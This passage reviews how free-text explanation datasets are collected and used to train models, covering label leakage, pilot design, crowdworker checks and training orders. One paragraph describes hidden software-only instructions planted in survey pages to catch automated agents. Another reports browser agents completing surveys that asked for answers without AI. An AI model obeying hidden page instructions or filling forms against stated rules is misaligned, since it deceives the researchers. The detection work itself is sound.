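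Sammani and colleagues treat a successful guess as a sign of quality. In their example, the question is "what animal is this?" and the explanation mentions a long neck and black spots. If a classifier can infer from the explanation that the animal is a giraffe, they assume that the explanation justifies the answer. But "it is a giraffe" would do at least as well on this test, so a high score doesn't show whether an explanation gives a reason or just restates the answer.

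Jiang, Lu and colleagues object to leakage because a restated or paraphrased label, which they call a "spurious shortcut", lets a model find the answer without using the rest of the explanation. One of their examples asks whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanation is that he is a person and that people can ride horses, which are bigger than people. The researchers add the sentence "The answer is True." They argue that a good measure should give both versions about the same score, since the added sentence explains nothing, and should give that sentence alone a low score.

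The two sides disagree less than it first seems. Jiang, Lu and colleagues object to restating the label, not to giving facts that make the answer obvious, and Hase and colleagues also try to separate an explanation's content from any direct leak of the label when scoring it. In practice, content and leakage are hard to separate. Adding "so the ball cannot be full of air" to the basketball explanation reveals more about the label but also makes the reasoning easier to follow.

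Whether leakage matters also depends on how researchers plan to use the explanations. Camburu and colleagues built a model that first writes an explanation and then predicts the label from that explanation alone. This design works only if explanations reveal their labels, and they justified it by noting that most e-SNLI explanations do. Leakage causes more trouble when researchers want to teach a model to reason about the input, because the model can copy the answer from the explanation instead.

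Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that researchers should not require explanations to be sufficient on their own. For example, the worker who wrote that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time expected the reader to know the question. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave T5 the input as well as the explanation, accuracy rose by 12.2 points on CoS-E version 1.11 and 5.6 on version 1.0, but by only 1.1 on e-SNLI. They attribute the small gain on e-SNLI to its instructions, which asked for self-contained explanations. Researchers who ask for such explanations should therefore expect more leakage, though these datasets also differ in task and labels.

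People seem to prefer explanations that leak the answer. Hase and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate explanations from workers and models on a five-point scale. On CoS-E, explanations from which T5 alone could predict the answer averaged 2.58, and the others averaged 2.44. On e-SNLI, the averages were 3.21 and 3.02. The differences are small, but ratings were more closely related to leakage than to whether T5 could predict the answer from the input and explanation together. Good explanations may leak more often, or raters may favor explanations that state the answer. Researchers would need ratings of the same explanations with and without the label to tell which.

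## Piloting the instructions and checking the answers

Researchers can test how a writing rule affects the explanations by running a pilot that uses the same items in every version of the task and assigns workers to versions at random. They also need to check the answers during the main collection, because some workers will paste one sentence into every box or submit text from a language model, regardless of the instructions.

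### A pilot with eight versions

Suppose researchers want explanations for photographs of activities, such as the one with the label "mowing lawn". They could vary three rules, each with two settings:

| Rule | First setting | Second setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | "I can tell the person is mowing the lawn because ..." | "How can you tell the person is mowing the lawn?" |
| Minimum length | None | Ten words |
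| Label | Allowed | Instructions ask workers not to write "mowing" or "lawn" |

Combining the settings gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. Both questions include "can tell", so they differ in grammar but ask for the same kind of reason. Each worker should see only one version, since someone who has read the ban may keep avoiding the label in a version that allows it.

The ban in this pilot is a written request. An in-browser check would block the banned words, so counting label mentions would not measure how workers respond to the instruction. If the researchers plan to use a check in the main collection, they should test it in the pilot and measure whether readers can still guess the label.

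For each version, the researchers should record:

- how many explanations contain the label's words, and how many restate it with synonyms;
- how often an explanation-only test recovers the label;
- whether people who see the photograph find the explanation accurate, and whether it gives any evidence;
- how long the text is and how long it took to write, which also determines the hourly pay;
- how many workers quit partway.

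The number of workers who quit matters because a demanding rule can drive away hasty ones. The remaining explanations would then look better even if nobody had changed how they write.

No published experiment appears to have varied prompt wording, length rules and banned words separately for free-text explanations. The closest is *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), in which 54 people watched short animations of traffic and answered four questions about what one car did. Three of the questions asked how the scene had influenced the car, why it had chosen these actions to reach its goal, and what changes would make it act differently. A separate group of 382 people rated the answers to these three questions and preferred those about influences and goals to those about possible changes, even after the researchers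 controlled for length.

These questions asked for different content, so the results are weak evidence about the choice between "because" and "how can you tell". They suggest that a prompt has limited control over what people write, since 73% of the rated explanations mixed at least two kinds of explanation. Raters also preferred longer explanations, so a general quality score alone might make the ten-word minimum look better than it is in the eight-version pilot. Asking raters about accuracy and evidence separately would be safer.

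Researchers have used similar designs for other writing tasks. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of a summarising task. *Causal Effects of Brevity on Style and Success in Social Media* (2019) describes an experiment in which workers shortened 60 tweets to eight randomly assigned lengths. The experiment included a limit just below the original length, to separate the effect of brevity from the effect of editing alone.

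The examples in the instructions should be the same in all eight versions, because examples can have a large effect. *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (2017) compared 13 versions of a paraphrasing task and found that switching to examples of vocabulary changes made the paraphrases more accurate but much less varied. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a dataset of explanations, gave its writers sample questions and answers but no sample explanations, to avoid influencing their idea of a good explanation.

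### How many explanations the pilot needs

Gyevnar and colleagues tested their questions on ten people at their institution and five crowdworkers. A pilot of that size can reveal confusing wording, but measuring the effect of a rule usually takes many more people.

Suppose that 58% of explanations name the label without a ban, as in CoS-E version 1.0, and that the researchers want to detect a fall to 30%. They choose a 5% significance level, which means that if the ban had no effect, they would wrongly find one in 5% of pilots. They also choose 80% power, which means that they would detect a fall of this size in 80% of pilots. The number of explanations needed in each of the two versions is approximately:

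n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. For a fall from 58% to 30%:

n = 7.84 × (0.2436 + 0.21) / 0.0784 ≈ 46

A fall from 58% to 50% is harder to distinguish from chance, and takes about 605 explanations per version.

The formula treats every explanation as independent, but explanations by the same worker tend to be alike. A worker who names the label once will probably do so again. If each worker writes m explanations and any two of them have correlation ρ, the researchers have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten explanations per worker and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8.

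| Fall in label mentions | Explanations per version, one per worker | Explanations per version, ten per worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 58% to 30% | 46 | 129 |
| 58% to 50% | 605 | about 1,700 |

Collecting ten explanations from each worker still reduces the number of workers needed from 605 to about 170 per version, but the researchers pay for nearly three times as much text. The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption, and a small first round can provide a rough estimate of it.

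These figures are for a comparison of two versions. Collecting 1,700 explanations for each of the eight versions would mean 13,600 in all. But four of the eight have the ban, so the researchers can pool those four and compare their total with that of the other four. They then need about 425 explanations per version, or 3,400 in all, and can use the same explanations to measure the effects of the question and the minimum length.

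The pooled comparison gives the ban's average effect. The ban might work better without a minimum length, for example if workers who have to reach ten words use the label as padding. Detecting an eight-point difference between the ban's effects with and without the minimum would take about four times as many explanations.

### Choosing and limiting workers

A qualification task shows whether workers understand the job before they produce any data. For *ACORN* (2024), a dataset of rated explanations, candidates wrote three trial explanations and the researchers picked 397 workers by hand. This probably improved the text, but the researchers were also selecting writers who fit their own idea of a good explanation.

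Training can also help. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports a randomised trial on collecting difficult questions for language models. Giving workers repeated feedback and making them requalify led to better questions. Asking them to justify their work, without rewarding good justifications, did not help on its own.

Workers who pass the test may still disagree with some labels. When workers can't choose the label themselves, Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest asking whether they disagree with it. A worker who thinks the man in the photograph is raking the lawn could then say so instead of inventing evidence that he is mowing it. The researchers would have to pay the same for either answer, or workers would soon learn to choose the better-paid one.

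Limiting the number of items per worker reduces the damage one careless person can do. If a single worker pasted "rivers flow trough valleys" into all 529 of the CoS-E items where it appears, a limit of 100 items would have prevented at least 429 of the copies. A script that compared each explanation with the worker's earlier ones could have caught the second copy.

The script should not automatically reject a sentence just because another worker has also written it. Two people could honestly write "A woman is a person" for different e-SNLI pairs. But if one worker submits identical text for unrelated questions, the researchers have good reason to check everything that person wrote.

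A few workers often make a large share of the errors. In the paraphrasing experiment, 8% of workers wrote half of the ungrammatical sentences, while 70% wrote none. Checking a few answers from every worker may therefore be more useful than checking a random sample of the whole dataset, because prolific workers would dominate the sample.

Limiting how many explanations each worker can write also keeps a model from learning the habits of a few writers. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite earlier work in which models overfitted to individual annotators when there was only one annotator for every 100 to 1,000 examples. They count e-SNLI among the datasets with small annotator pools, but they rely on the average of 860 explanations per worker that Camburu and colleagues report, which is impossibly high for a dataset of that size.

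Strict limits on how many explanations each person can write require many workers. ACT-X has 54,090 explanations, three for each of its 18,030 images. A limit of 100 per worker would require at least 541 people, and a limit of ten would require at least 5,409. The highlight study *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* had about ten items per annotator, but its final data contain only 7,458 annotations.

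Collecting several explanations per item, from different people, makes bad ones easier to spot. For example, a sentence about rivers stands out beside two explanations that mention a lawn. Having several explanations also preserves different valid reasons for the same label. The drawback is that fewer items are covered. The money spent on three explanations for each of 18,030 images could have bought one for each of 54,090.

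### Judging and editing

Automatic checks cannot verify that an explanation is true or relevant, so some researchers pay other workers to read it. Wiegreffe and Marasović call this "collect-and-judge" when these reviewers only rate the explanation and "collect-and-edit" when they can also change it.

Judging is simple but expensive. WinoWhy used five judges for every reason and a strict cutoff, so it paid for about seven judgments per reason in the final dataset. Researchers can save money by starting with two judges and adding more only when those two disagree. They can also publish the ratings so others can choose a stricter or looser cutoff.

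Judges need clear instructions for items whose label they doubt. The rating form in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) includes the instruction, "You may disagree with the Answer, but you should pretend it is correct". This keeps ratings of the explanation separate from judgments about the label. The writers, or judges in a separate task, should assess whether the label is right.

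However, crowdworkers may not be reliable judges. In the trial with repeated feedback, they agreed with one another much less than experts did, and feedback based on their assessments did not make the questions harder for models. It therefore makes sense for researchers to judge a sample themselves and compare their ratings with the workers'.

An editor can fix an explanation that a judge would have to reject. If a worker writes "he is mowing the lawn with a machine", an editor could change it to "he is pushing a machine, and the grass behind it is shorter", which keeps the detail about the machine and adds evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer editing because it brings a second person's wording into each explanation and may reduce the effect of the first writer's habits. They cite a study of natural language inference in which workers produced fewer patterns that gave away the label when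 they edited hypotheses instead of writing them from scratch.

That study did not involve explanations, so the advantage is plausible but untested for them. Editors can introduce their own habits, so limits per worker should apply to them too. Keeping the original text beside the edited version would let other researchers check what changed.

### Text from language models

ACT-X, e-SNLI and CoS-E all predate ChatGPT. Workers on a new project can give a photograph and its label to a language model and paste in the answer. The pasted text would easily meet a minimum length and would usually obey a ban on repeating the label, but it would not show how people explain the label.

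Estimates of how often this happens vary enormously:

| Source | Participants or responses | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 168 Prolific workers, July 2023 | Classifier attributed about a third of summaries to a model |
| Xu and Malkin | 50 Prolific workers, July–August 2025 | 8% suspected |
| Xu and Malkin | 49 Mechanical Turk workers, July–August 2025 | 83.7% suspected |
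| Retraction Watch | About 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies | Under 1% probably not written by a person |
| Retraction Watch | 400 responses from a 13th company | About 16% flagged |

Prolific is a crowdwork platform for researchers. The two middle rows come from *A Penny for Your Prompts*, for which Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on both platforms, with the same entry requirements, so the gap mostly reflects who answers on each platform. The last two rows come from Retraction Watch's article *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, which covers a study that Prolific funded and that used Prolific's own detection tool.

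The fall on Prolific from a third to 8% does not show that workers there stopped using language models, because the two studies set different tasks and used different methods of detection. Summarising a medical abstract in at least 100 words is much more tedious than answering a few questions about drones. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific participants in which about two-thirds said they had never used a language model for open-ended answers. Workers have less reason to use a model for a one-sentence explanation than for a long summary, but a task may ask for hundreds of explanations.

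#### Detecting it

Xu and Malkin recorded what participants copied, pasted and typed. They suspected a participant of using a model if that person copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open-ended question, or admitted using one. They could not confirm these suspicions.

The ten-word threshold would need lowering for short explanations, since the average in VQA-X is 8.64 words. Workers could also read a short answer from another window and type it in, which would leave no trace of pasting. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* also looked for answers with far fewer keystrokes than their length required, but this would not catch retyping either.

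Completion speed seems to be a poor clue to language model use. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed text from language models, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant.

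Some workers who use a model admit it when asked. Of the 31 workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues could identify most confidently as model users, 11 admitted it. In Xu and Malkin's study, 38.8% of the Mechanical Turk workers in the basic survey admitted using a model, but nobody on Prolific did.

Prolific offers an automatic check for machine-written answers and reports that, in its own tests, 98.7% of the answers the check flagged were machine-written. This figure does not measure how many machine-written answers the check misses.

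Another method is to hide an instruction meant only for software in the page, such as an order to mention hazelnuts. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends this for detecting automated agents, but warns that browser reading modes and accessibility tools can reveal the hidden text to people. Researchers should test the page with such tools first, or they may mistake a blind worker for a bot.

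#### Deterring it

Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 27.6% of summaries came from a language model when they used neither requests nor technical hurdles to discourage it. Asking workers directly not to use a model, and showing the source text as an image so that they could not copy it, reduced the estimate to 15.9%. Asking for a summary "in your own words" had no clear effect. Showing the input as an image would help little in a task like ACT-X, where the input is already a photograph and current models can read it.

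Asking workers directly not to use a model may make their summaries worse. Among the summaries that seemed to be written by people, those from workers who had been told not to use a model contained fewer of the abstract's key terms. Some of these workers may have put in less effort, but the classifier could also have mistaken more of the good machine-written summaries in the other groups for human ones.

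Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific workers to promise not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, compared with four of the 50 workers they didn't ask. The difference could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting for 51 workers. They still suspected at least 27.5% of using a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence. Because the answers got worse, Xu and Malkin recommend leaving pasting enabled and recording it. Veselovsky and colleagues add that disabling pasting prevents researchers from using it as a sign of model use.

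Browser agents, which can fill in a whole form, make these records less useful. Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Gemini and Claude each refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity completed it seven times. In the other surveys, Claude's typing produced no ordinary keyboard events, which was a clue that an agent was filling in the form. Newer agents, or agents given more careful instructions, may behave differently.

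A direct request, a record of pasting and a question at the end take little effort, so an explanation project can use all three. Researchers should tell workers what the page records and pay those who admit using a model, since a penalty would discourage honest answers. Because detection is uncertain, Velutharambath and colleagues suggest running the analysis both with and without the suspicious text. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed such text, 25 excluded it and six kept it without special treatment.

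### What to publish with the data

Other researchers cannot judge the effect of a rule if they don't know that it existed. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend publishing the interface, screenshots of it or the exact instructions. They also want researchers to list every constraint, state whether an explanation needs to meet it to be valid, and note how it might affect models. For a new dataset that used the ACT-X rules, the list might look like this:

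| Rule | Enforcement | Reason | Needed for a valid explanation? | Possible effect on models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete "I can tell the person is doing (action) because ..." | Form supplies the opening | Asks for visible evidence | No | Output that starts in the middle of a sentence |
| At least ten words | In-browser check | Blocks one-word answers | No | Padding |
| Do not mention the activity | Written request | Discourages restating the label | No | Odd synonyms for common objects |

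The enforcement column is important because asking workers to follow a rule can produce different text from enforcing it with a check. Researchers should also publish the exact list of banned words, the number of submissions that each check blocked, and any changes they made to the rules during collection. An anonymous code for each worker would let others find duplicates and test a model on text by writers who are not in its training data. For new datasets, researchers should also report the collection dates, the platform, the policy on language models, and how they handled suspicious text.

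Current practice falls well short of this. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks of all kinds in 1,603 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2025. Most papers reported how the researchers had found their annotators and how many items those annotators had labelled, but few described the instructions or training:

| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
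| --- | --- |
| Recruitment | 90.4% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

A language model extracted these details. Its labels matched the researchers' final labels about as often as two human readers agreed with each other. The true rates may be lower, because the sample favoured papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract.

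Since 2022, major language-processing conferences have used a checklist with questions for authors about their data and annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear effect on reporting, which was already improving before the checklist and improved more slowly afterwards. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes scoring datasets on whether their documentation includes instructions, rubrics and examples. A score might encourage researchers to release these files, but anyone repeating the collection with one rule changed would still need the exact wording.

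## Training explanation models on the collected text

An explanation model produces a label and an explanation, and researchers can train it to produce either one first. In predict-then-explain, the model chooses a label for the input and then justifies that label. In explain-then-predict, it writes an explanation from the input alone, and a second step uses the explanation to choose the label. Most workers saw the label before they wrote, so predict-then-explain is closer to how they produced the training text.

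### The two orders

Let x be the input, y the label and e the explanation. Each order splits the probability of a label and an explanation into two steps:

- Predict-then-explain: p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) × p(e | x, y)
- Explain-then-predict: p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) × p(y | x, e)

The two products are equal, so a perfect model would behave the same way in both orders. Real models do not, because the steps differ in difficulty. The first step of explain-then-predict has to write without a label, and the probability of its text depends on every label that the text might support:

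p(e | x) = Σ p(y | x) × p(e | x, y), summed over the possible labels y

The explainer therefore has to choose a label before it can write a specific explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset whose sentences are annotated for several tasks, such as identifying word senses and what pronouns refer to. A model given only the sentence would write the same explanation for every task.

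Label leakage affects explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain models differently. In explain-then-predict, a leaking explanation reveals the label to the classifier. If an e-SNLI model begins its explanation with "not every", the label is in effect already "neutral", and the classifier only has to recognise the phrase. In predict-then-explain, leakage cannot change the label, because the model predicts it first. But if workers often paraphrased the label, the explainer can learn to guess many of their words from the label without using the input.

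### Explanations or captions as training text

Park and colleagues trained PJ-X, a predict-then-explain model, on ACT-X and VQA-X. They also trained it on ordinary image captions to test whether these would work as well as explanations. They scored the output with CIDEr, which measures how many distinctive phrases a text shares with the reference explanations.

| Training text | Answer given to the explainer | VQA-X | ACT-X |
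| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations | Correct answer | 73.4 | 58.7 |
| Descriptions | Correct answer | 36.2 | 20.3 |
| Explanations | Model's own prediction | 71.3 | 22.0 |
| Descriptions | Model's own prediction | 35.2 | 10.4 |

Training on explanations at least roughly doubled the score in every case. The measure is biased toward this result, because a model trained on captions will share fewer phrases with explanations even if its text is sensible. Human judges also preferred the model trained on explanations, but by a smaller margin. They rated 38.2% of its ACT-X explanations at least as good as the worker's, compared with 22.9% for the model trained on descriptions.

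The ACT-X score fell from 58.7 to 22.0 when the explainer had to use the model's own prediction, while the VQA-X score hardly changed. A likely reason is that an ACT-X label gives the explainer much of the content to write about. Given the label "mowing lawn", a model can mention a mower and grass without finding either in the photograph, and a model given the wrong label will write about the wrong objects. A VQA-X answer is often only "yes" or "no", and the explainer can already get the topic from the question.

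Training PJ-X to write explanations also changed how it weighted regions of an image. The researchers compared the weights it assigned while writing with regions that people had marked as evidence. On ACT-X, the correlation was 0.39 for the part of the model that explains and 0.01 for the part that only predicts the activity. On VQA-X, it was 0.34 and 0.22. The researchers had not trained the model on the marked regions, so it must have learned something from the workers' sentences about which parts of a photograph matter.

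### Both orders on e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues tried both orders on the same dataset. Their predict-then-explain model reads the premise and hypothesis, chooses one of the three labels, and then writes an explanation that begins with the label as a word. During training the label was always the correct one, but during testing it was the model's own. The researchers trained both steps together by minimising a weighted sum of two errors:

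L_total = α × L_label + (1 − α) × L_explanation

The weight α was necessary because the explanation error adds up over all the words in the text, while the label error comes from a single choice. Among the values tried, from 0.1 to 0.9, α = 0.6 gave the best label accuracy on the validation set, so it was kept.

Even with this weight, the explanation error makes up most of the sum. The model's reported uncertainty implies an average error of about 2.4 per word, or roughly 31 for an explanation of average length, which comes to more than 12 after multiplying by 0.4. A model that guessed the label at random would have a label error of about 1.1, or about 0.7 after multiplying by 0.6. The choice of α also had little effect on accuracy, since the best model reached 84.37% on the validation set and the model without explanations reached 84.30%.

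Camburu and colleagues trained two models for explain-then-predict, one to write an explanation from the two sentences and another to choose the label from the explanation alone. The researchers built versions of the first model with and without attention, which lets it focus on particular words of the input as it writes. They then graded explanations of the first 100 test pairs by hand.

| Model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
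| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explain-then-predict, no attention | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explain-then-predict, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The models that explained first were about two points less accurate on labels but wrote much better explanations, though the order was only one of several differences. Attention accounts for about half of the rise in explanation correctness from 34.68% to 64.27%. The researchers also selected the predict-then-explain model for its label accuracy and the two explain-first models for how well they predicted the workers' words, which could be expected to favour better explanations in either order. The 34.68% covers only the 80 pairs that the predict-then-explain model had labelled correctly, so its explanations were usually wrong or incomplete even when its labels were right.

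The researchers hoped that explain-then-predict would give people more reason to trust a correct label. As support, they cited a model that saw only the hypothesis and got 66 of 100 labels right but scored only 6.83 out of 100 for its explanations. Shortcuts that are enough to choose a label are therefore rarely enough to explain it. The full models could still have used shortcuts, since they also saw the premise and could copy its words into a familiar pattern.

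### Explaining before answering in CoS-E

CAGE, the explain-then-predict system of Rajani and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. The researchers train GPT, an early language model, to continue a question and its answer choices with the worker's explanation. The input ends with the words "commonsense says".
2. GPT writes an explanation for every question in the training and validation sets.
3. BERT reads the question, GPT's explanation and one choice at a time, and picks the most likely choice.

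CAGE raised validation accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6% on version 1.0 of the questions, which offers three choices per question. On the test set of version 1.11, which offers five, CAGE got 55.7% right and plain BERT got 56.7%. BERT's test accuracy rose to 58.2% when it trained with the workers' explanations and answered the test questions without any explanations.

Some of the failures on version 1.11 came from the second model, BERT. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT generated the explanation "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens." This names the correct option, "dresser drawers", but BERT chose another. BERT could also rely too heavily on an explanation. When the researchers replaced 50 explanations with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the 50% that BERT reached without explanations.

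Rajani and colleagues also trained GPT in the opposite order, giving it the answer followed by "because" as input. The two versions often wrote identical text, or text that differed only in word order or in the choice it named. Giving the model the answer sometimes clearly did not help. For a question about the feeling you can get from knitting, the version given the answer repeated the question.

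Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a T5 model that wrote only the explanation with one that produced the answer and the explanation together. They then used another T5 model, trained on workers' explanations, to recover the correct answer from each generated explanation.

| Dataset | Workers' explanations | Answer and explanation together | Explanation only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 90.52% | 89.11% |
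| CoS-E 1.0 | 84.84% | 62.00% | 53.47% |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 68.63% | 53.15% | 45.45% |

The explainer trained without answers did worst on all three, as expected if it has to infer the label itself. The small gap on e-SNLI is also consistent with this, since a model can learn the typical form of explanation for each label there without being given the labels.

When the other T5 model was also given the question, adding the generated explanations made it less accurate than it was with the question alone. On version 1.0 of CoS-E, accuracy fell by 12.1 points with text from the explanation-only model and by 6.2 with text from the joint model, while the workers' explanations raised it by 21.3. CAGE did improve accuracy on the same questions, but its BERT model had trained on GPT's explanations and could learn how much to rely on them, whereas T5 had trained on text by workers who knew the answer.

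### Workers' habits in model output

Before training CAGE, Rajani and colleagues removed explanations that said only that the answer "is the only option" that was correct or obvious. More specific sentences with the same construction stayed in the dataset, such as "confession is the only vocal action". After training, GPT used the construction to make plainly false claims. Besides the sentence about linens, it wrote that "knitting is the only thing that is relaxing". When the researchers applied the model to short stories without further training, it explained one story's ending with "pickles are the only thing that can be found in a jar". The paper gives examples but no count, so we do not know how common the construction was. But the examples show that a model can still learn similar wording after one template is deleted.

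A model trained on ACT-X can likewise learn to restate a label in other words. In *Uni-NLX*, Sammani and Deligiannis trained one model on seven datasets, including ACT-X and VQA-X, and put all of them into the form "the answer is ... because ...". ACT-X has no questions, so they added "What action is this?" to every image. For one photograph, the model answered "felling trees" and explained that the man was wearing a safety helmet and using a chainsaw "to cut down a tree". The helmet and chainsaw are evidence, but the last phrase restates the label. The explanation would pass a check for the exact label, and also a check for each whole word in it, because it has "tree" instead of "trees".

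Training one model on datasets with different writing rules had mixed results. The combined model had a higher CIDEr score than separate models of the same design on ACT-X (67.7 vs. 63.5) but a lower one on VQA-X (81.1 vs. 89.2). Among models first trained to write captions, the combined model scored lower on both datasets when only correct answers were counted. The seven datasets also differ in task, length and source, so the cause is unclear.

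Sammani and Deligiannis used ChatGPT to write two of the seven datasets. For one, ChatGPT wrote 50 descriptions of each of 1,000 categories without seeing the photographs, and the researchers attached most of the descriptions to three images each. The combined model consequently explained "robin" by listing features of the species, including a length of 9 to 11 inches. These explanations describe robins in general and may mention things that are not visible in the photograph. The ACT-X prompt instead asked workers for visible evidence.

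### Training with explanations that leak less

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* asks whether explanations still help a model once leakage is under control. Its headline result is that adding explanations to only 5% of the training questions improved T5 by 47.22% on CoS-E and 57.14% on ECQA. Both figures are relative gains:

| Test questions | Trained without explanations | Trained with 5% | Gain in points | Relative gain |
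| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoS-E, no leak and useful background | 40.68% | 59.89% | 19.2 | 47.22% |
| ECQA, sentences shuffled | 54.95% | 86.35% | 31.4 | 57.14% |

The researchers controlled for leakage mainly in the test. For CoS-E, they trained T5 on a random sample of explanations, including ones that leak the answer, then examined the 59 test questions whose explanations add background knowledge without revealing the answer. The 19.2-point gain on these questions amounts to about 11 more correct answers. For ECQA, they only shuffled the sentences. The shuffled text still reveals the right option, so the ECQA figure measures the benefit of explanations that mostly leak the answer.

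The baseline also makes the gains look larger. Both versions of T5 were given explanations during the test, but the baseline had been trained without them, and the unfamiliar text lowered its accuracy on the full set of CoS-E questions from 57.0% to 46.1%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from learning to handle the extra text. On ECQA, the gain would still be large if measured against the 57.0%. For the 59 CoS-E questions, the paper does not report the baseline's accuracy without explanations.

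T5 trained on all the ECQA explanations in their original order answered 97.8% of the questions correctly when the test explanations were in that order too, but 76.3% when the researchers shuffled them. T5 trained on shuffled explanations got 96.6% right on shuffled ones. The first model had learned to rely on the answer being at the beginning, although the sentences contained enough information to identify it wherever it appeared.

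Models can also learn to depend on explanations. When T5 was trained with an explanation for every question and tested without any, it scored below the 57.0% baseline, with 48.2% after training on CoS-E and 38.1% after training on shuffled ECQA. When only 5% of the training questions had explanations, the drop was about three points. Researchers who want a model to answer without explanations should therefore leave them out of much of the training data.

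Workers' explanations won't be available for new questions, so the researchers also trained T5 to write its own. When given this text at test time, T5 models that had trained on explanations from the same source answered about 44% to 46% of questions correctly, again below the baseline. But when the test used workers' explanations, models trained on T5's text did nearly as well as those trained on human text, scoring 76.7% compared with 78.5% on CoS-E, and 93.4% compared with about 97% on ECQA. Models could learn how to use an explanation from the generated text, but it was a poor source of information about new questions.

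One possible reason is that the explainer, as in CAGE, wrote explanations for the same questions it had trained on. These would have been more reliable than its explanations for new questions, so the answering model would have learned to rely too heavily on explanations.

### A few good examples in a prompt

Large language models reduced the number of human explanations needed from thousands to a few dozen. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, researchers prompted GPT-3 with 8 to 24 items, each with its correct answer and an explanation. They then gave it a new item with its answer and had it write the explanation. Mechanical Turk workers compared GPT-3's explanation with the one in the dataset. The researchers tried two sets of examples, one from the dataset's workers and one they had written themselves.

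| Dataset | Source of the examples | Preferred the worker's | Tie | Preferred GPT-3's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoS-E | Dataset | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E | Researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA | Dataset | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| ECQA | Researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | Dataset | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| e-SNLI | Researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

GPT-3 improved on all three datasets when its prompt contained the researchers' examples, and it improved most on CoS-E, whose own explanations are the weakest. With CoS-E examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reproduced the misspelled sentence "rivers flow trough valleys". A bad sentence can do more harm in a prompt than in a large training set, because it may be one of only a dozen examples, but it is also much easier to find and replace.

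Workers may have preferred GPT-3's text partly because it was more fluent. In one example, the question is what results from applying for a job, and the answer is "being employed". GPT-3 wrote, "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." All three judges preferred this to the CoS-E explanation, "being employed applying for job", and two of the three preferred it to the ECQA explanation, which mentions the interview between applying and being employed. GPT-3's sentence is more fluent than the CoS-E text, but it too only links the question to the answer.

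Separate ratings support this reading. Judges found GPT-3's explanations more grammatical than the workers' but less informative than those in ECQA and e-SNLI, in the sense that they added less new information. The judges' ratings of overall acceptability correlated with grammaticality (0.31) but hardly at all with new information (0.05). Selecting explanations by these preferences could therefore produce a dataset of fluent text that adds little information.

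The researchers proposed that crowdworkers judge explanations instead of writing them. GPT-3's single best attempt satisfied all three judges for 46.3% of the commonsense questions and 31.5% of the e-SNLI pairs. With four more attempts per item, at least one of the five satisfied all three judges for 79.5% of the questions and 51.2% of the pairs. The researchers then trained a filter on the judgments to select the good attempts. Judging is quicker than writing, and several people can judge the same text, but they can only choose among the reasons the model generated.

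### Human and model authors on hard items

Saha and colleagues compared explanations by people and by a later version of GPT-3 for the fill-in-the-blank sentences. They measured each sentence's difficulty by training a classifier and recording its confidence in the correct answer throughout training. For each test sentence, they gave GPT-3 the correct answer and the five most similar sentences that workers had already explained.

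On easy sentences, GPT-3's explanations supported the answer about as well as the workers' did, but the workers wrote more general rules. For example, GPT-3 wrote about affording "a new car" where a worker wrote about "expensive purchases". On hard sentences, judges preferred the workers' explanations on both measures, with win rates 40 percentage points higher for supporting the answer and 38 points higher for generality. GPT-3's grammar was as good as the workers' on both easy and hard sentences.

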